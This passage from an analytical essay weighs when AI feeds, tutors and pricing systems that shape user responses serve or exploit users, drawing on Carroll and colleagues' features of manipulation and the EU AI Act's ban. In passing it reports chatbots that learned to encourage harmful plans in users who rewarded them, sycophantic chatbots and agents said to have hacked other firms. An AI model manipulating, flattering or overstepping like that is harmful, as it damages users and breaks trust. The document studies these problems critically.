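The designer of a language tutor may withhold answers because learners then try harder, and the designer of a feed may mix in short clips because viewers will put up with them. Both designers move first and plan around the user's response, so the structure of the game does not tell us which of them serves the user. Four criteria can help:

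- *Welfare*: is the user better off than under a named alternative, such as no system, simultaneous play, or a fully aligned system that cares only about the user's payoff?
- *Disclosure*: would the leader's gain survive if the user knew the policy?
- *Endorsement*: if the system changes what the user wants, would she approve of the change, and does her approval come before or after it?
- *Exit*: can she leave or switch to another service at low cost?

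The table applies them to four cases. The seller gives items away for 600 days and then charges 1 each for another 600, and the buyer values each item at 0.50. The last row is the feed that gets a gardening fan to like true crime.

| | Welfare | Disclosure | Endorsement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half feed | Worse than simultaneous play | Gain survives | Tastes don't change | Depends on rivals |
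| Seller with a learning buyer | Worse than a fixed price of 0.25 | Gain disappears | Tastes don't change | Free, but the buyer stays |
| Tutor that withholds answers | Better than answers on request | Gain survives | Learner wants the change | Easy between lessons |
| Feed that cultivates a taste | Depends on which tastes count | Depends on the viewer | Depends on when we ask | Depends on rivals |

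### Why a transparent leader can still take from its users

The half-and-half rule gives the viewer 0.5. Simultaneous play or a fully aligned feed would give her 1, the most she can get in this game. But if an evening without the feed is worth only 0.3 to her, the company can truthfully say that she benefits from its product. So a claim about welfare means little until we know the comparison. Simultaneous play is the best comparison for judging the commitment, since only the order of moves differs.

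The rule passes the disclosure test. Disclosure removes gains that depend on users being mistaken about the policy, but the viewer already knows the share of clips, and the company earns 2.5 because she knows it. The committed shopping assistant also passes, since its users know that half of its recommendations are wrong and follow them anyway.

A good alternative feed would protect her better than more information would. Suppose a rival feed shows long videos every evening, which are worth 1 to her, and the trouble of switching reduces that value by c per evening. If clips fill a share p of her evenings on the old feed, staying gives her 1 − p and switching gives her 1 − c. The company can then raise p, and with it her loss, only as far as c, or to one half if c is higher than that. With c = 0.1, the company earns 2.1 and she gets 0.9. If the rival also used the half-and-half rule, however,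 she would gain nothing by switching, even with c = 0.

The seller's scheme is the reverse. A buyer who values the item at 0.50 ends up with no net gain, whereas a fixed price of 0.25 would have given her a net gain of 300. She could have stopped on any day at no cost, but this did not protect her because she did not realise in time that she should.

Disclosure would have protected her. A buyer who knew the plan would take the free items for 600 days and then stop, which would leave her 300 ahead. Only buyers who value the item at 1 might still pay that price, so the seller would average at most 150 per buyer, less than the 400 from the secret plan or the 300 from the best fixed price.

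### Withholding answers and cultivating tastes

Suppose working out a translation takes a learner 2 units of effort and is worth 5 to her later, because she will remember it. Reading the answer takes no effort and is worth 2 later. Skipping the sentence is worth nothing. Over the whole course, she does best to work it out, for a payoff of 3. But if she gives later benefits only half their weight during the exercise, reading the answer seems worth 1 to her and working it out only 0.5, so she asks for the answer if the tutor will give it. If the tutor refuses, she works out the translation, since that still seems better than skipping it, and her payoff over the course is 3 instead of 2.

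The learner can know this rule in advance, and it works better if she does. If a tutor gives in at the third request, the learner will soon ask three times for every sentence. She also approves of the change in herself, because she signed up to learn the language.

The timing of exit matters more here. If the student could switch off the tutor's refusals in the middle of an exercise, she would, and the commitment would be worthless. Letting her switch them off only between lessons keeps her in charge of the course and still allows the tutor to help her.

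A company could also use the same refusals to exploit her. If it charges by the month, it might withhold so many answers that a six-month course takes eight months. Someone watching one lesson might not notice the difference, but a learner who knew the reason would probably switch to another course, so the company's gain depends on her not knowing it.

Welfare can't tell us whether the true-crime feed serves or exploits the viewer, because the answer depends on whether we judge by her initial or final tastes. We have to ask which change she would approve of, and decide when to ask her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform could ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. They warn that some of these wishes conflict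 with platforms' interests, and that it may be wrong to respect others.

Before a feed changes a viewer's taste, she can't easily approve of a taste she has never imagined, and afterwards the feed has already shaped her judgement. Requiring her approval at both times would be cautious, but it would rule out many welcome surprises. A looser rule would let her consent to a kind of influence without knowing the exact result. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics.

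If the company told viewers that it was showing them true crime until they liked it, some would skip the videos and others would be curious. A viewer who comes to like true crime will also be less willing to leave, but people are reluctant to give up anything they enjoy, including services that treat them well. The exit criterion should therefore count obstacles to leaving, such as lost data or a subscription that is easy to start but hard to cancel, and exclude the value of the service itself.

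### Four features of manipulation

Philosophers have long disagreed about what manipulation is. AI systems make the question harder because they can learn to influence people in ways no designer intended. Carroll and colleagues compare possible definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether a path runs from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. In the true-crime feed, a path runs from the videos through the viewer's taste to her viewing time. A system may not act on an incentive, since training may be too short or the data too limited. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definition of manipulation has to include incentives, but they expect incentives to cause much of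 the manipulation that systems learn.

*Intent* here means that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that it has a mind, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the system. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A robot car shows intent if it stops cutting in once drivers no longer brake for it, but not if it cuts in at random.

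*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person is aware of is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not. It is less clear what she has to be unaware of. For instance, the seller's buyers see every price but not the plan behind the prices.

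By one definition, a system harms a person if they would have been better off overall had it not acted. This definition has the same problem as the welfare criterion, because someone has to decide what would have happened instead. For a recommender, the comparison could be random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

By this account, the half-and-half rule is not manipulation, because nothing about it is covert. It is more like a monopolist's high price. Exploitation is therefore a wider category than manipulation, and a law against manipulation will not cover all of it.

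A definition can also be too broad. Some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, which would cover the language tutor. Carroll and colleagues object that this would also cover a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Such a system is useful only if it changes what students believe.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

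Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
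3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are the best evidence of how the authorities will read the law. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

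The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect serious injuries and took no proper precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant to improve people's health.

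The guidelines normally use an average member of the affected group as the standard, but they allow authorities to examine the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. An authority that considered only an average user might miss cases like the chatbots that learned to encourage harmful plans only in the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded the encouragement.

The ban can apply even when people know about an attempt to influence them, if they cannot resist it. The experiment with warning banners supports covering such cases, since the banners made people trust a sycophantic chatbot less but had no detectable effect on how they judged their own conflicts. A leader can therefore still gain after disclosing its influence, either because users have no better option, as in the feed game, or because knowing about the influence does not stop it from working.

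The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. The table compares it with the account by Carroll and colleagues.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Useful for prevention, perhaps not part of the definition | Not a condition |
| Intent | Hard to measure, but leaving it out covers accidents | Not necessary if the effect is there |
| Covertness | Probably necessary | Typical, but not necessary |
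| Harm | Hard to define without value judgements | Necessary, and must be significant |

None of the four cases clearly falls under Article 5(1)(a). The half-and-half feed doesn't impair the viewer's ability to make an informed decision. The seller's scheme might distort decisions, but the loss of a few hundred small payments may not be significant harm. EU consumer law is a more promising remedy because it prohibits misleading practices without requiring significant harm. The European Commission notes that accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decision.

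The tutor is unlikely to be banned. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster is not manipulative if it operates openly and users freely consent. The true-crime feed would probably be allowed too, because a new taste in videos is not a significant harm. A feed that made children dependent on it could be banned under Article 5(1)(b), which separately prohibits AI that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm by taking advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances.

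The harm requirement can conflict with the law's stated purpose of protecting autonomy. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The European Commission places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. A critic who objects to hidden influence as such would reject that reasoning, at least if the smokers had not agreed to the technique.

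### How far the ban is in force

Companies have had to comply with these prohibitions since 2 February 2025, but the enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. Companies with the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation.

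EU member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight had done so, according to 高's article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) reviewed the list of prohibited practices before enforcement began. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list, largely because nobody yet had practical experience with it. Slightly more than 10 percent of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed further bans. Several raised addictive design and "dark patterns", which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices. The Commission replied that the existing bans cover the worst cases, and promised to monitor these practices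 along with AI companions and mental-support chatbots.

Early attention under the AI Act has gone to other problems. In October, the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 2 December, new prohibitions took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Such systems are much easier to recognise than a feed that slowly changes what people want, so we will not learn much from these bans about how authorities would judge such a feed.

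### The case for nudging, and objections to it

Nudging means changing how people encounter a choice so that their behaviour shifts predictably, without removing options or changing economic incentives. The person who designs the choice is a leader who relies on how people respond. Carroll and colleagues mention the default on organ donor forms. It greatly affects how many people register because changing it takes effort.

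Suppose 70 of every 100 viewers want to stop watching at eleven o'clock and 30 want to keep watching. The feed can play the next video automatically or pause at eleven, and viewers can change this setting. Sixty percent of viewers leave it unchanged.

| Default | Viewers who get the evening they want | Viewers still watching after eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Next video plays | 58 | 72 |
| Feed pauses | 82 | 12 |

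With the pause, 24 more viewers do what they intend, and nobody loses an option. Viewers have to start with one of the two settings, so the company cannot avoid influencing them. This is the strongest argument for benevolent leadership, because it applies even to a company that would prefer to leave its users alone.

A critic of paternalism would ask how the company knows what people want. The pause keeps 18 viewers from spending the evening as they intended, and a designer who thinks late viewing is unhealthy may be too quick to assume they are mistaken. The company could instead ask everyone to choose a setting when they sign up, which would serve all 100 viewers if they answered accurately and did not mind the question. Asking works well for a bedtime setting but poorly for a system with thousands of settings, most of which users will never think about.

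Other critics object to the method even when the result is good. A default works because people don't get around to changing it, so it may bypass their judgement instead of informing it. Carroll and colleagues note that, on this view, even beneficial nudges often do harm. Telling users about the default doesn't fully answer the objection, since they may still not get around to changing it. A more convincing reply is that viewers who decided in the afternoon to stop at eleven have already used their judgement, and the pause helps them act on it. This reply doesn't apply to viewers who never made such a decision.

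Influence that doesn't work through argument can also be acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking tell people nothing new, yet don't clearly seem manipulative. The pictures are in plain view, and a smoker can consider whether her reaction to them is a good reason to quit.

The most serious practical objection is that the nudge's designer may not share the users' interests. In the example, automatic play keeps 72 people watching after eleven, six times as many as the pause does, so a company that sells advertising has a strong reason to choose the default that serves fewer people. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who describes market manipulation as "nudging for profit". They also discuss *hypernudging*, in which a system uses large amounts of data to adjust its nudges continually. Everyone can see and discuss a single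 default for organ donation, but a personal nudge that changes every evening is much harder to notice or compare.

These objections are good reasons to restrict benevolent leadership, but not to abandon it. A bedtime pause that users can see, reverse and review later is easy to defend. Nudges become harder to defend as they become more personal, harder to reverse or more profitable for the company.

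### A leader who means well but misjudges the user

Suppose the language tutor's designers want what the learner wants but wrongly assume she is learning for a holiday. She spends months on conversation and fails a written exam. The tutor has left her worse off than a better-informed one would have, but nobody exploited her, because the designers gained nothing from the mistake and would change the course if they discovered it.

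If a leader picks the policy it estimates is best for the user, the error in its estimates limits how much she can lose. Let u be the user's true payoff from a policy, once she has responded to it, and û the leader's estimate of that payoff. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The leader may overestimate the policy it picks by up to ε and underestimate the best one by up to ε. The user therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy, and this limit shrinks as the leader learns more about her.

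When a leader is exploitative, its better knowledge of users can leave them worse off. A feed company that is unsure how precisely viewers respond has to leave them a larger payoff, which it can reduce once it is sure. One way to tell a mistaken leader from an exploitative one is therefore to look at what it does with better information about its users.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, as we would expect of a company that had misjudged its users, although concern for its reputation could have led to the same decision. The Chinese video platform that told viewers to go to bed also seems to have misjudged them, since their night-time use rose by almost 15 percent. A company that saw such a result and kept the reminders to gain the extra viewing would then be exploiting its users.

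Good intentions don't remove responsibility. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they are reckless about how they pursue an aim. Similarly, the European Commission says the ban does not apply to a system whose manipulative behaviour is merely incidental, as long as the provider took appropriate measures against significant harms that were reasonably likely.

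Precautions matter most when a mistake is profitable. A company may sincerely believe that people want whatever they spend the most time on, and it will have little reason to check if acting on that belief makes money. Asking a random sample of users a month later whether they are glad they spent that time would test the belief more directly than another measure of engagement.
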